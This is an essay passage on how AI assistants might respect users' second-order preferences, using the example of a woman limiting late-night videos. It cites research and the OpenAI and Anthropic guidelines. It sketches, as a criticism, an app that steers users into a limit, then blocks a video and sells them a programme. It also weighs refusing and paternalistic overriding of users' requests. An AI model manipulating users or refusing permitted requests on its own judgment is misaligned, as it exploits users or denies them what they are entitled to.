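Kanwal and Tran describe a similar conflict, in which someone works longer hours to support their family and the extra hours begin to harm the family. They suggest revising the goal to serve the commitment behind it. But many lapses have no deeper meaning. On some nights Joan may ask for another episode only because the last one ended on a cliffhanger.

The company behind the assistant may also have helped create the second-order preference. For example, a company that sells a sleep programme might have its app show Joan the previous night's viewing time in red every morning, when she is tired, and ask whether she would like a limit. She says yes, and at eleven the app declines to play a video, reminds her that she asked for this, and offers her the sleep programme at a discount. Joan's second-order preference is sincere, but the company encouraged it and now treats it as permission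 to block the video and sell her the programme.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn that long conversations with an AI make it hard to separate preferences users would report themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. The wording of even a neutral-looking question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. Joan might agree to a strict limit if the app asked whether she wanted to stop wasting her evenings, and to a looser one if it asked whether she wanted to keep some time for herself.

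In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, which is evidence that platforms can influence people on a large scale. The study did not measure what people wanted to want, so it supports the worry about Joan only indirectly.

### Limiting how far a system can change someone

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five constraints. They call these "meta-preferences", but the constraints are limits on what a system may do, unlike the second-order preferences that a person like Joan has. In her case, they would require roughly the following:

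- **Inner coherence:** The assistant should not worsen the conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her longer-term commitments and her values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** At the end of some period, she should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline, such as having no assistant.
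- **Epistemic integrity:** The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain it is what she wants, the more the assistant should keep her options open.

The constraint on reflective endorsement is not enough by itself, because it judges the whole period by the preferences Joan has at the end. A company could meet it by making her so fond of late-night videos that she stopped regretting them. Bounded influence should prevent this. On each day t, designers would measure the gap between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline, and keep the total within a budget B:

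gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gap_T ≤ B

Suppose we could rate Joan's desire for late-night videos from 0 to 10, and that it would stay at 8 without the assistant. With the assistant's help, it falls to 7 on the first day, 6 on the second and 5 on the third, and stays there. The gaps between these ratings and 8 add up to 6 over the first three days, and each later day adds 3, so the total after thirty days is 87. A lasting change therefore keeps using up the budget, even if Joan asked for the change and is delighted with it.

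Kanwal and Tran recognize part of this problem. They say a baseline without intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not for cases such as addiction, where people may need help to change. They leave the choice of baseline, measures and thresholds to future research, and report no test of the constraints.

Carroll and colleagues showed that existing ways of training AI implicitly favour a person's preferences from different times. A system that learns from Joan's past behaviour favours her earlier preferences. One that learns from ratings she gives afterwards favours her later ones, and one that maximizes engagement favours whatever she wants at eleven.

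Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious criterion that avoids choosing between these moments. A system may act only in ways that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this criterion would often do nothing. In Joan's case, even doing nothing favors one of her preferences over the other. An inactive assistant gives her what she wanted at breakfast if she has to request each video, but what she wants at eleven if the next episode starts automatically.

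### Asking her

The assistant could instead remind Joan of what she said at breakfast and ask whether she wants to make an exception. This takes a few seconds and lets her say that she has quarrelled with her sister or that she had forgotten about the limit.

OpenAI recommends something close to this in its Model Spec, its formal framework for how models should behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example added in the revision of 29 October 2026. A user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask a single question, then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask anything, presumably because the user wasn't worried about that kind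 of order.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's reasoning for this approach. OpenAI thinks that a model fails people if it only follows instructions literally, but risks paternalism if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows the person those priorities and lets them make corrections. In Joan's case, the system would show her what she said at breakfast.

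Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) takes a similar position but relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants its Claude models to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, to respect their right to make decisions about their life, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve their skills.

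Joan's request at breakfast resembles the programmer's wish to improve, so it is some evidence that she would not endorse an endless supply of videos. But she might reach different conclusions if she reflected at breakfast than if she reflected at eleven. OpenAI's rule is more predictable, since the system follows her later instruction once she confirms it. Anthropic's approach gives the system more room to notice that she is lonely or exhausted, but also to misjudge her.

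Both companies admit that their models may not behave as intended. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully reflect the revised document. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against their makers' published specifications and found that Anthropic's models adhered most closely. But the audit predates both companies' current texts, and its main scores relied on each company's own model to judge the answers. It also measured whether models follow their specifications, not whether people like Joan benefit when they do.

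One weakness of asking is that Joan has to answer at eleven, when her desire to watch is strongest. She may soon learn to tap "yes" without reading the question. On a night when she has good reason to watch, the question may feel like nagging.

It might help to ask the person earlier in the day why they want to limit late-night videos. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent why people care about things and how their values fit together. Neither a ranking that puts the video above sleep nor an instruction to limit late-night videos includes those reasons. In one version of their approach, a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. An assistant might ask someone who wants to live healthily whether they care about enjoying physical activity or about improving their test results.

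If an assistant asked Joan what makes a late evening go well, she might say that she loves laughing at the clips her brother sends, but hates reaching midnight unable to remember what she watched. The assistant could then let her brother's clips through and turn off autoplay. This would serve her better than playing everything or refusing everything.

Edelman and colleagues criticize the use of second-order preferences to correct people's preferences, because it requires outside judgements about what is good or authentic. But their own approach requires such judgements too, because they want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. Someone has to decide whether Joan's hour of comedy expresses a value or only a taste.

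They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, although researchers have tested one part. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in each case. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people will accept the method for choosing shared rules, but it is not evidence that an assistant could use it to help one person decide when to go to bed.

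### Limits she can revoke

Joan could also set precise terms herself. At breakfast she might allow one episode after ten o'clock, exempt her brother's clips, and require a ten-minute wait before she can lift the limit. The assistant would enforce those terms and add nothing based on its own inferences. This mild form of precommitment is hard to call paternalistic, because she chose the limit, knows what it is and can lift it.

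The harder decision is how difficult a limit should be to lift. Under OpenAI's rule, Joan could order her lava cake at once by saying that she wants it despite having told the model to stop her. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, at least by making an override considerably harder. This seems right, since a limit that Joan can lift with half a sentence is little more than a request for confirmation. But a limit she could not lift at all would keep her from watching the video her father's nurse sent one night about changing his dressing.

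Suppose, using invented figures, that Joan asks for a video on ten nights. On seven of them she would regret watching it, and would lose 4 points of well-being each time she did. On the other three she has a good reason to watch, and would lose 6 points if refused. Being asked loses her 0.5 points and stops her on three of the seven bad nights. The ten-minute wait stops her on five of them, and loses her 1 point whenever she sits through it.

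| Rule | Cost on the seven bad nights | Cost on the three good nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the video | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Refuse | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Ask | 19.5 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Ten-minute wait | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The wait does best here because it stops most of Joan's lapses and rarely gets in her way otherwise. If she had a good reason to watch on six of the ten nights, refusing would do 36 units of harm and playing the video only 16. The result also depends on how often a wait stops her, which a company could measure by experiment. The harm of regret would be harder to check, because Joan might regret an evening only because her mother would have disapproved.

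A limit she can revoke therefore does not solve every problem. She may have set it out of shame, or accepted it because the company had already ticked the box. Ten minutes would be far too short for someone with a serious gambling problem, who might do better to choose a wait of several weeks or give a friend the password. The rule also does not cover people who have never set a limit. An assistant should probably follow their present request unless the danger is serious, and make the settings easy to find.

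Joan could reduce the risk of keeping a bad limit by giving it an end date and reviewing it when she is neither tired nor in the middle of a series. The app could show her how often she had lifted the limit and ask whether she was glad she did, without suggesting an answer. If she then let the limit expire, the assistant should not renew it on the assumption that she forgot.
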